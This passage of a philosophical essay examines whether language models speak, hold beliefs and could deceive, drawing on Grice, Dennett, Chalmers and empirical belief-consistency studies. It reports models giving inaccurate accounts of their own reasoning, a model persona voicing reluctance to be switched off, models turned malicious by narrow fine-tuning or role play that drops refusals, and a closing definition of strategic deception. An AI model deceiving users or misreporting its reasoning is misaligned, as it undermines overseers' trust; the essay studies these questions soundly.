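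A language model's developers have a much vaguer intention. They want its replies to be accurate and helpful, but none of them intended this user to believe that it is raining, and they usually warn users that replies may be wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The ruling does not show that anyone at Air Canada meant what the chatbot told him, because a company can be liable for a statement that nobody in it meant.

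On Grice's account, the model could be the speaker only if it intended the user to believe something and to recognise that intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that it has the intentions needed even for literal meaning, and they reject the reply that we can assume it defers to human speakers. Grice's conditions are demanding for people too. A two-year-old who shouts "Rain!" is telling her father something, though she may have no thoughts about why he will believe her. Leighton observes in *Do LLMs Speak?* that theories built around human speakers often seem ill-suited to systems that produce fluent text without a human sort of mind.

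Readers can learn from a machine even if it isn't telling them anything. Mallory connects the study of chatbots with the question of how people gain knowledge from scientific instruments. A barometer has no intentions towards the person who reads it, but she can rely on it if she knows when it is likely to be wrong. The same could be true of a language model, although its errors are harder to predict.

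### Taking subjects at their word

Grice starts with the speaker's intentions. Dennett's method for studying people starts with the noises they make. He called it heterophenomenology, the study of how things seem to someone else, and Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, insists that psychologists already practise it. In outline, an experimenter does the following:

1. She records the sounds that come from the subject's mouth. Presses of a button also count if she and the subject have agreed what they mean.
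2. She interprets the sounds as speech acts, such as reports, questions and requests.
3. She uses them to compile a catalogue of what the subject believes about his own experience.
4. She accepts the catalogue as an account of how things seem to him, and leaves open whether his beliefs are true.

Dennett admits that the last step would be odd anywhere else. If he took it when someone burst into his laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, he would write down "subject S believes the building is on fire" and ask what it was like to believe that.

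The same reserve is useful in experiments. When the psychologist Roger Shepard showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether they were views of the same object, most said that they turned one of the objects round in their minds. Shepard checked this by timing their answers, and found that practised subjects took about a second longer for each extra 60 degrees of rotation. This did not settle the matter, because other psychologists soon found different explanations for the timing. The subjects were authorities on how the task seemed to them, but not on what their brains were doing.

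Chalmers, whose objection Dennett quotes, thinks that scientists go further than heterophenomenology and trust a report about experience unless they have a particular reason to doubt it. Dennett challenged him to describe an experiment that this attitude would allow and heterophenomenology would not, and Chalmers conceded that both could allow the same experiments. The difference may therefore not matter much with people, but it matters more with a language model, because its training on human descriptions of experience is a particular reason to doubt its own reports.

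When a model prints "I can picture the rain on the window", the second step is already in dispute. Dennett says in a footnote that interpreting a subject presupposes an intentional system "capable of meaningful communication". So we can't use the method to establish that the model is a speaker, only to find out what it believes if it is one.

### What Shakey could say about itself

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett applies the method to Shakey, a wheeled robot that engineers at the Stanford Research Institute developed in the late 1960s. Shakey had a television camera and could tell boxes from pyramids. Its program found the boundaries between light and dark in the camera's picture, turned them into a line drawing, and examined the corners for shapes that only a box would have. People could watch these stages on a monitor, but Shakey worked just as well with the monitor unplugged.

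Dennett imagines asking Shakey how it recognises boxes. It might describe the patterns it looks for in long strings of 0s and 1s. It might say that it draws lines round the light and dark areas and then looks at the corners. Or it might say that it doesn't know, and that some things just look boxy. Dennett thinks each answer is true in its way, because each describes the process at a different level of detail. Shakey's answer depends on how much access its designers give its language system to its vision system.

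A machine therefore seems to need access to its own states if its print-outs are to be reports of them. The state has to help produce the words, and the words have to change when the state does. If engineers gave Shakey a new vision program that recognised boxes by their colour, a real report would change, while a stored sentence about corners would stay the same and would now be false. Dennett later acknowledged that he had skipped the question of how engineers would extend Shakey's very limited powers of speech, but he saw no obstacle in principle.

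Researchers can test a language model for this kind of access. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it said that it had added the 6 and the 9 and carried the 1, which is the method schoolbooks teach. The error shows that the model's explanation came from somewhere other than the process it was supposed to describe. People also give wrong explanations of how they reached a decision, so the error doesn't show that the model believes nothing about itself.

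### Parrots and recordings

A parrot can learn to say "It's raining" from its owner, and a loudspeaker can play a recording of the same words. An experimenter who treated every meaningful sound as a speech act would credit both with beliefs about the weather. Critics often compare language models to parrots or loudspeakers, and in 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the models a lasting name, "stochastic parrots".

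The method doesn't have to accept the parrot or the loudspeaker, because it applies only to intentional systems. A recording plays on unchanged if someone asks it a question, so attributing a belief to the loudspeaker doesn't help us predict anything. There may still be a speaker, such as the forecaster who made the recording. An ordinary parrot says "It's raining" in any weather and does nothing else to suggest that it believes this. But we have to check each case. Alex, a grey parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained for about thirty years, could look at a tray of objects he hadn't seen before and answer questions about their colour, shape or number, so being a parrot wasn't enough reason to dismiss his answers.

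Language models also adapt their answers to new questions, so the comparison with a recording fails. The comparison with Alex is closer, but it leaves open what his words were for. He might have been trying to tell Pepperberg the colour of a key or to get a nut.

### Dennett on counterfeit people

By 2023, anyone could hold a conversation with a machine that seemed to tell them things. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay for The Atlantic, Dennett called artificial people who could pass for real ones online the most dangerous artefacts in human history. He thought they could destroy the trust on which a free society depends, just as counterfeit money can destroy confidence in a currency. He wanted laws against making them or passing them on, with penalties as severe as those for counterfeiting money. He also proposed a watermark for artificial speakers, like the pattern on banknotes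 that stops many photocopiers from copying them.

The essay names Dennett's intentional stance as part of the danger, because people adopt it towards anything that seems to talk sensibly, and even experts find this almost impossible to resist. This warning can be consistent with his theory that successful prediction is enough for belief, since he had always required more of a person than of a believer. A machine could therefore have beliefs and still be a counterfeit person. In *Conditions of Personhood*, he was content to treat a chess computer as having beliefs, but he said that a person must also be able to take the intentional stance towards others and to communicate in roughly Grice's sense.

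The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, with David Schwitzgebel, trained GPT-3 further on Dennett's writings. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and collected four of the model's answers to each. Experts on his work then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, and succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The model's answers were often ones he might have written, but he had not said any of them. On this evidence, style and opinions are poor guides to who is speaking.

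### The chat game

In *What are large language models doing?* (2024), Keith Frankish, a philosopher who worked closely with Dennett's ideas, asks what a language model would have to want in order to tell anyone anything. He chooses Dennett's theory because it is the most favourable to the model, and still concludes that the model tells us nothing. Dennett approved of his line of argument but died before Frankish could show him the final version.

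Frankish first shows that the model has beliefs by this standard. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a woman called Sally should go there if she wanted to see where Balzac, her favourite author, was married. We could have predicted the gist of these replies by attributing to the model a single belief, that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and some general knowledge about weddings. The result was not perfectly stable, since in another trial ChatGPT said the wedding was in Paris.

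Explaining an action takes a desire as well as a belief. Frankish uses J. L. Austin's distinction between three things that people do with words. Saying "You should go" is a locutionary act. In saying it, a speaker may advise someone to go, which is an illocutionary act. If she convinces him, that is a perlocutionary act. People say things because they want to advise, warn or persuade. Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. Frankish argues that a language model has no needs that advising anyone could meet, since it doesn't have to feed itself, reproduce or keep friends.

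He therefore attributes a single desire to the model, to play what he calls the chat game. A player receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that are cooperative by human standards, meaning informative enough, true or well supported, relevant and clear. These standards also come from Grice, and users can change them for a particular session, for example by asking for fiction or verse. On this account, the model says that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it believes this, believes that saying so is a good move at that point, and wants to play. A chess computer moves its bishop for a similar reason. The model never asserts, advises or apologises, on this view.

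Frankish considers a simpler game, in which the model wants only to predict the next word. He rejects this interpretation because an observer would have to attribute a mass of detailed beliefs about word sequences to the model before predicting anything. He is less sure whether the model believes that Balzac was married in Berdychiv or only that a certain sentence is good to use. He suspects that both interpretations would predict the same replies, and if so, there would be no real difference between them.

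His argument that the model has no needs is weaker than it looks. A chess computer gains nothing from winning, yet Dennett says it wants to win because this predicts its moves. By the same standard, we should ask whether saying that the model wants to inform the user predicts anything that saying it wants to make a good move in the chat game does not. Suppose the user says her screen has gone blank and she can't read the replies. A system that wanted only to play the chat game well would only have to produce a suitable reply, but one that wanted to warn her about a storm would look for another way to reach her and check that the warning had arrived.

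Nobody could run this test properly on models that could only print text. Current assistants also send messages, edit files and try again when something fails. Frankish attributes more than one desire to human speakers because their words fit with many other things they do, so his reasoning supports attributing more desires to these assistants too. Their behaviour doesn't yet show that they want to inform us, since an assistant may resend a message simply because it has learned to complete tasks.

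### Whose beliefs does a character voice?

A player in the chat game can write fiction, and perhaps everything a model says is a kind of fiction. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose that a chatbot's replies are a character's lines. The training text contains many conversations, and the model continues a new one as a suitable kind of person would, usually a helpful assistant. If the character says "I don't want you to switch me off", it doesn't follow that the model wants anything.

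Shanahan and his co-authors suggest that a chatbot's model maintains many possible characters at once, and that each reply narrows the range. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and answers questions about it. If a chatbot plays and the user regenerates the final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies, so it seems never to have chosen one. Here the words "I am thinking of an object" belong to a character, and the machine need not contain anything that corresponds to them.

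Shanahan and his co-authors warn against looking behind a model's character for an actor with her own beliefs, because on their view the underlying model has no beliefs or goals of its own. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, makes a related objection to attributing even quasi-beliefs. He argues that if a user can reverse what a model seems to believe by telling it to play a villain, the attribution describes a context-dependent prediction, not a psychological state.

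Recent experiments suggest that some roles change a model more than others. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews work in which researchers made models play historical figures convincingly while leaving their internal markers of truth and falsehood largely intact. A model playing Darwin in this way voices Darwin's beliefs but seems to keep its own record of what is true. When researchers instead trained models on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, some became malicious on unrelated subjects, and more of their internal states changed. Behaviour also differs with the depth of the role, as a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model that researchers have pushed further into the role does not.

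A line that a model prints while playing a role may come from the role alone, or from something that affects nearly everything the model does. An observer can often tell which by interrupting the performance. Suppose a user asks a model playing a Victorian sailor whether she really needs an umbrella for her walk home. If the role is shallow, the model should give her the same advice the assistant would have given.

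### The thing we are talking to

Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new being has emerged from their long conversations with a language model. They often name this being, which Chalmers calls Aura. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he asks what they have been talking to.

Chalmers rejects the trained model as the speaker, because it is an abstract mathematical function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs fits it. He also rejects the hardware, because a data centre in New York may process one message and another in Texas the next, while each chip also works on other people's conversations. That leaves the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens, which he calls a virtual instance. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares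 it to an online shopping basket, which is a real thing that a customer can rely on even though many machines around the world maintain it.

A company may also switch models in the middle of a conversation, for example to a slower one for a difficult question. Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same thing, which he calls a thread. A thread is a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation's history from the last, much as a person carries memories from one day to the next. He attributes only quasi-beliefs to it, and admits that these require little, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has them too.

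Beckmann and Butlin disagree about the switch, because a model carries forward more than the words on the screen. For each token, it stores numbers that it can use to choose later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the choice that follows the 101st token can use 64,000 links to earlier tokens (100 positions × 80 stages × 8 channels), each carrying 128 numbers.

Some of these numbers may amount to a plan. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. A state that stood for "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the second line, and it steered the line towards that ending. If another model takes over after the words "His hunger", it receives the text but not the plan, and may end the line with "habit" instead. If the same model moves to another server, it usually has to recompute its states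 from the text, but it gets almost exactly the same ones back, including the one for "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the mind changes when the model does, but not necessarily when only the server does.

This is a good argument if beliefs and intentions are inner states. It is less persuasive to an interpretationist, who would ask whether one set of beliefs predicts the replies before and after the switch. Congdon imagines two models alternating token by token and, without having tried it, expects their combined reply to be coherent. An interpretationist could then treat the pair as one speaker, though someone who thinks a speaker must have a continuous inner plan could not.

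Beckmann and Butlin add two further candidates based on personas, their term for stable characters with fairly coherent values and traits. They rely partly on research by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and found that the roles differed mainly along a few directions in the models' activations. One direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon. In a conversation that pressed a model about its inner life, the activations drifted away from the assistant's end of this direction, and the model began to talk like Aura. It stopped talking that way when the researchers limited the drift.

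In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took such a conversation and altered the numbers that the model had stored while producing its past replies, but left the text unchanged. When they asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the change and a "language model" all ten times after it. So the character depended at least partly on the stored numbers, not just on the transcript.

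An instance-persona is a stretch of a virtual instance during which a single persona is active. A model-persona is whatever mechanisms in a model produce a given persona, in any conversation. All the candidates can be told apart in the following example. On Monday, a user talks to model A, which starts as a helpful assistant and gradually becomes Aura. The company then switches the conversation to model B, which reads the transcript and continues as Aura. On Tuesday, the user starts a new conversation with model A, meets the assistant again, and coaxes it into becoming Aura. This Aura says, "I am glad you came back."

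| What the user is talking to | How many there are in the story | Has she met Tuesday's Aura before? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Two: A and B | Yes, because both conversations involved A. |
| The thread | Two: Monday's conversation and Tuesday's | No |
| The virtual instance | Three: A on Monday, B on Monday, A on Tuesday | No |
| The instance-persona | Five: the assistant and Aura on A on Monday, Aura on B, then the assistant and Aura on A on Tuesday | No |
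| The model-persona | Three: A's assistant, A's Aura and B's Aura | Yes, although this Aura remembers nothing of Monday. |

The persona views make behaviour easier to predict, because each candidate has fairly consistent values. But people can survive a change of character. The railway worker Phineas Gage became rude and impulsive after an iron rod passed through his brain, and we still say that one man lived through the accident. Monday's Aura can also draw on everything the assistant learned earlier that day, which makes it look like the same individual in a different mood. The model-persona has the opposite difficulty, because if two users give Aura conflicting news in separate conversations, a single mind believes both stories and cannot notice the conflict.

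Personas would also need reasonably sharp boundaries, or there would be no fact about when one gave way to another. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three personas: the assistant, a malicious character and Aura. Lu and colleagues' study of 275 roles is the only one of its kind, and it used fairly small models. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that Beckmann and Butlin treat the evidence as preliminary.

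We may not need to attribute every belief to the same candidate. If a user tells a model that it is pouring in Leeds, this affects only her conversation, so a belief about the rain belongs to that conversation at most. If the model prints in almost every conversation that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and behaves accordingly in most of the roles it plays, we can attribute that belief more widely. How widely depends on how far the model's conversations agree, which researchers can measure.

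## Testing belief attributions on language models

Researchers can test empirically whether attributing beliefs to a language model predicts what it does. They need a way to score the predictions and a rival description for comparison, since a description that mentions beliefs may predict well only because almost any description would.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast between stances into a calculation. Suppose an observer has a record of everything a system did, and considers two kinds of explanation. If the system is a device, it follows a table that pairs each kind of input with an output. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually does what best serves that goal. She works out how probable the record would be under each kind of explanation. If she was undecided beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

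$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})=\frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}}+M_{\text{device}}}.$$

Here $M_{\text{agent}}$ is the probability of the record averaged over all the goals she considers, and $M_{\text{device}}$ is its probability averaged over all the tables. Averaging penalises flexibility, because a set of tables large enough to contain a fit for almost any record gives each table only a tiny share of the average.

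Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 100 trillion possible tables assigning a move to every situation. Treated as an agent, it has only four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both kinds of system may make occasional mistakes.

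In one trial the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The chance of exactly those moves was about 1 in 82,000 for an agent and 1 in 77 million for a device, so the probability that it was an agent came to

$$\frac{1/82{,}000}{1/82{,}000+1/77{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.999.$$

Dennett's test for patterns gives the same result, because a good code uses fewer bits for more probable records. Describing the moves takes about 16 bits in a code based on goals and 26 in one based on reactions. When the triangle ran in circles, its movement favoured the device explanation by a factor of more than 200 million. When it reached the blue balloon by a roundabout route of 66 steps instead of 36, it still counted as an agent, because simple reactions would have been even less likely to take it there.

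The method can also give a confident answer when both explanations are bad. After 100 random moves, it gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device. But assuming that a fair four-sided die determined each move would have made those moves about twenty times more probable than the device explanation did. The calculation only compares the two explanations, so a bad one can still get a high probability if the other is worse.

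In these trials, every possible agent knows the way to the balloons, and the only unknown is which balloon it wants. To test for belief, a researcher instead has to establish what the system is trying to do and then infer what it takes to be true.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder fix the aim by stating it in the question. They tested nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three fields.

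- In medicine, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In Werewolf, a party game in which ordinary players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, the model read the transcript of a game and judged one of the players.
- In social science, it read the materials of a survey experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average answer.

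Each case came with sixteen questions, and the model reasoned in writing before it answered each one. Three asked how likely something was, for instance that the patient was ill. The model answered one with a number, one on a five-point scale, and one by choosing between five ranges. The other thirteen questions asked for a decision. One asked whether to screen the patient, and the other twelve covered four decisions, each in three different wordings.

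The three wordings of a decision look different but should get the same answer. Here is one triplet, worked out for a model that puts a patient's chance of being ill at 25 per cent and for one that puts it at 40 per cent.

| Wording | At 25 per cent | At 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent. | Do not screen. | Screen. |
| Accept a bet that gains 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not. | 2 × 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.25 points. Decline. | 2 × 0.40 − 0.60 = +0.20 points. Accept. |
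| Decide whether to screen, if missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one. | Screening costs 0.75 on average and not screening 0.50. Do not screen. | Screening costs 0.60 on average and not screening 0.80. Screen. |

A bet that pays $r$ points to one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above $1/(r+1)$. Smolin and Wilder used 2, 4, 9 and 19 for $r$, which gives thresholds of about 33, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

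They then suppose that a single hidden number, $z$, lies behind all sixteen answers about a patient. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill. For each decision $j$, the chance that the model says yes depends on $z$ in this way:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\,\text{logit}(z),\qquad \text{logit}(z)=\ln\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

The numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ depend on the question but not on the patient. Together they fix the cut-off, the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. $\beta_j$ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely, and a larger $\beta_j$ makes the answers change more sharply at the cut-off. Suppose a model's cut-off is 33.3 per cent and its $\beta$ is 4. It will screen 76 per cent of patients to whom it assigns a 40 per cent probability of illness,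 and 16 per cent of those to whom it assigns 25 per cent. If its $\beta$ is only 1, the figures are 57 and 40 per cent, and its degree of belief hardly helps to predict its answer.

The test depends on keeping this formula simple. A single number can have infinitely many digits, so an observer could use a complicated enough formula to read any sixteen answers out of it, much as Searle could find a word processor in his wall. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves, and two hidden numbers instead of one, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

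They fitted the formula to about four-fifths of the cases and kept the rest for testing. For each new patient, they hid the thirteen decisions, inferred $z$ from the three judgements of likelihood, and predicted the decisions. Then they did the reverse, predicting the judgements from the decisions.

### Strong models and weak ones

One of their scores is the proportion of pairs that the prediction puts in the right order, among pairs of cases in which the model gave different answers. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions were much less accurate for less capable models, broadly in line with those models' general ability.

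Smolin and Wilder then tested the formula on kinds of question to which they had not fitted it. They fitted it to two of the wordings and predicted the answers to the third by inserting the cut-off that the instruction implied. They also fitted it to two of the fields and predicted decisions in the third, then changed both the wording and the field at once. For the strongest models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. The predictions were less exact for Werewolf when $z$ came only from the judgements of likelihood. For weaker models, accuracy fell much further.

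Weaker models transferred badly partly because their cut-offs changed with the wording. Many said yes to a bet only at a higher probability of disease than when the same decision was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder think that even these models have something like degrees of belief, since a stronger belief still makes a yes more likely under each wording. But they think the models do not consistently convert those degrees into the probabilities mentioned in the instructions. People who dislike gambling might show the same pattern. The effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

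An observer can learn most of how a strong model will decide about a patient by asking it how likely the patient is to be ill. The model's stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power (above chance) that all its other answers gave together. Weaker models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions much less well.

Another experiment bears on whether these beliefs belong to the trained model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two of the less powerful models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each of 30 cases per field five separate times. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for a probability five times. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. In a follow-up, a model's answers after one piece of reasoning helped predict its decisions after another, but answers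 given after the same reasoning as the decisions usually predicted them better.

So when the same model discusses the same patient in two conversations, part of its opinion is common to both and the rest comes from its reasoning in each one. The proportion probably depends on the subject, and these were uncertain cases, in which reasoning can support either conclusion.

### Models that bet against themselves

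Other researchers have found models acting against their stated beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were. They then gave each model an imaginary $100, told it the odds on a prediction market, and instructed it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model chose the better bet by its own estimates more than 79 per cent of the time, and several strong models chose the wrong side more often than not. Each model mostly picked the same side when the researchers changed how it was supposed to value money, which indicates that the bets were not random.

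Nearly all the models had bet sensibly on a fair coin in a trial run, so they seemed to understand the task, but the trial didn't test whether they could bet against an outcome they expected. If a model thinks an event is 70 per cent likely and the market's figure is 80, it should bet against the event even though it expects the event to happen. Some of the wrong bets may come from missing this, which a fair coin can't reveal because heads and tails are equally likely. The market's figure might also have changed the models' beliefs, but a model that moved part of the way from 70 to 80 would still be below 80, so this explains small bets better than bets on the wrong side.

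Pal and colleagues ran two further experiments. In one, models answering trivia questions could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They generally searched more when they were less confident, but the correlation was weak, and close to zero for some combinations of model and method. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should abandon an answer more readily when it is less confident in it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, while the Gemini models were no more consistent than much smaller models.

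A similar mismatch appears when wrong answers are penalised. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, a model should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that models often give useful estimates of their own uncertainty but mostly go on answering when penalties are high, despite instructions to avoid them.

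Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for a subtler gap. Suppose that a model gives two patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in one and not in the other. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than others with the same figure, its decisions must draw on something that the figure leaves out. In symbols, with $a$ for the decision, $\theta$ for the patient's true condition and $p$ for the stated probability, a complete report of belief requires

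$$a\perp\theta\mid p,$$

which means that once we know $p$, the decision gives us no further information about the true condition.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed, but most of the failures were small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the true condition by an average of 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. They also tested the rule that a higher stated probability should move a model towards decisions that make more sense for a sick patient. Nine of the sixteen combinations clearly followed this rule, and only one clearly broke it.

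Stated probabilities can also conflict with one another. If a model gives a patient a 40 per cent chance of being a smoker, and a chance of disease of 30 per cent if the patient smokes and 10 per cent if not, it should give 18 per cent when it isn't told whether the patient smokes. The models that Yamin and colleagues tested typically made much larger errors on such sums than a standard statistical program trained on the true frequencies. Smolin and Wilder cite *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, a 2026 paper by Chacha Chen and colleagues, as further evidence that models' probabilistic beliefs break the rules of probability, but they point out that people's beliefs do too. Such failures are therefore stronger evidence against describing a model's belief as an exact probability than against describing it as a belief.

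### Do the results conflict?

The main studies compared different things.

| Study | Where the belief comes from | What the model decides | What counts as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | A number inferred from several answers | Whether to screen, vote, bet or run an experiment | A simple formula, with a cut-off fitted to each question, predicts the decisions. |
| Pal and colleagues | A stated probability, the model's odds of answering yes, or repeated answers | How to bet, whether to search, whether to stand by an answer | The bet is on the side that the belief favours, or the model searches and gives way more when it is less sure. |
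| Yamin and colleagues | A stated probability | Whether to diagnose, rule out or defer | The decision contains no information about the patient that the probability lacks. |

Yamin and colleagues' results fit fairly well with Smolin and Wilder's, and Wilder worked on both studies. A strong model can leave a little out of its stated figure and still be highly predictable. When Smolin and Wilder applied a version of Yamin and colleagues' test to their hidden number, the average violation for highly capable models was below 5 per cent of the rate at which the condition occurred.

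These findings are harder to reconcile with Pal and colleagues' results. The strength of the models explains part of the difference, since Pal and colleagues tested older models, and the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study were inconsistent too. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) also found that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly. But strength can't explain all of the difference. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, models that did better on a task were only moderately more consistent (an average correlation of 0.51), and consistency was only weakly correlated with how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy (0.17).

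The way of asking may also matter, though Pal and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. One of their methods measured the odds that a model would reply with a bare T or F, whereas Smolin and Wilder always let the model reason first. But when Pal and colleagues told the smaller open models to answer succinctly, without extended reasoning, those models became slightly more consistent about when to give way to a user.

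The difference in how the papers define success probably matters more. Smolin and Wilder's main test fits a separate cut-off to each question, so a model that always demands unreasonably good odds still counts as predictable. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the best one available. A person who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely and refuses a bet at two to one would do badly on Pal and colleagues' measure, but if she refuses all such bets, her friends can still predict what she will do. But a fixed amount of caution doesn't explain why a model would regularly bet on the wrong side.

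Separating these explanations would require running the same recent models on both sets of tasks. For now, the evidence supports attributing degrees of belief to strong models when they face a single, clearly stated decision, but gives less support when they have to deal with a market, a tool or an argumentative user.

### Would a risk formula pass?

A short medical formula could also pass most of Smolin and Wilder's test. Imagine a calculator that works out the risk of kidney disease from a patient's age and whether he has diabetes:

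$$\text{logit}(z)=-5+0.05\times\text{age}+1\ \text{(if diabetic)}.$$

For a man of 70, the calculator gives a risk of 18 per cent without diabetes and 38 per cent with it. Suppose a programmer adds sixteen rules, one for each question. One rule prints the risk as a number, for example, and another accepts the two-to-one bet if the risk is above a third. All sixteen answers now depend on the same number, so an observer could predict the decisions almost perfectly from the printed risk. The calculator would also do well when the questions were reworded, because its rules use the right cut-offs, but few people would say that it believed its patients were ill.

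An interpretationist can answer that the calculator, like the thermostat, is better explained as a device, because three numbers and sixteen rules describe it completely. Nobody has such a short description of a language model.

That answer is good only if somebody has looked for a rival. The rivals that Smolin and Wilder report are more flexible versions of their own formula. A tougher rival would predict the language model's decisions directly from the facts the model is given, without a hidden belief. In the kidney cases, which give only a dozen facts about each patient, such a rival might do very well. It would have far more trouble with the transcript of a Werewolf game, where a single remark can shift suspicion from one player to another. If the hidden number still predicted the decisions there and the rival did not, the case for attributing beliefs would be much stronger.

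A more serious objection comes from a program that turns the text of each patient's profile into a random-looking number between 0 and 1, always the same for the same profile, and feeds that number to the sixteen rules. Its apparent beliefs have nothing to do with kidneys, but they are perfectly coherent. It would even satisfy Yamin and colleagues' condition, because the number it prints contains no information about the patient's health and its decisions add none.

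So answers can agree perfectly with one another while ignoring the evidence. People know other things about GPT-5.6, such as how often it is right, so they don't suppose that it works like the silly program. To show that $z$ is a belief about the patient's kidneys, an experimenter would have to change the profile. The number should rise sharply when she adds a blood test showing failing kidneys, and stay the same when she moves the appointment from Tuesday to Wednesday.

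Beyond coherence, Smolin and Wilder mainly show that one language model can handle a range of cases. It produced a workable number for patients, werewolves and survey experiments, and used it in much the same way in all three fields, whereas the calculator is useless for Werewolf. The difficult part is getting from a page of text to that number, and a system that can do so for almost any text has a much better claim to beliefs than a formula for kidneys. But their test starts after that step, so it measures how a model uses its estimate and largely ignores how the model formed it.

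The sixteen questions are also closely related. They all mention the disease or involve a bet on it, so they do not meet Bennett's unity condition as well as questions about umbrellas, washing and cricket would. Freire and colleagues recall that Descartes considered the fitting use of words in indefinitely varied circumstances the only reliable outward sign of thought. By that standard, sixteen questions about one patient are a small sample. Smolin and Wilder say researchers should now try belief-based predictions on tasks other than single decisions.

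The model reasons before each answer, so its answers may agree simply because it estimates the risk afresh each time, reaches roughly the same figure from the same profile, and then applies the rule in the question. In that case, no belief about the patient needs to persist from one answer to the next. A doctor with a poor memory who reread the notes before every decision would be just as consistent, and most people would say that she had an opinion each time. Those who think a belief is a lasting inner state would also want to look inside the model.

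A stated confidence may also measure something other than belief. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's confidence in an answer reflects how firmly it is committed to that answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. People can also defend a claim more stubbornly after making it in public. Smolin and Wilder's models were judging a patient, a player or an experiment, not the quality of their own answers, so Kumaran's finding may not apply to them. But showing that the stated confidence predicts the models' decisions isn't enough to rule out that it measures commitment, because commitment would predict them too.

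### Lies, deceptions and motives

Attributing deception is harder than attributing a belief about a patient because it involves several claims. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring something about. To show that a model has deceived a user about the rain, an observer needs evidence that the model believed it was raining, that it wanted the user to believe otherwise, and that it said the day was dry for that reason. If the observer is 90 per cent sure of the first claim, and 90 per cent sure of each later claim assuming the earlier ones are true, she should be only about 73 per cent sure of all three.

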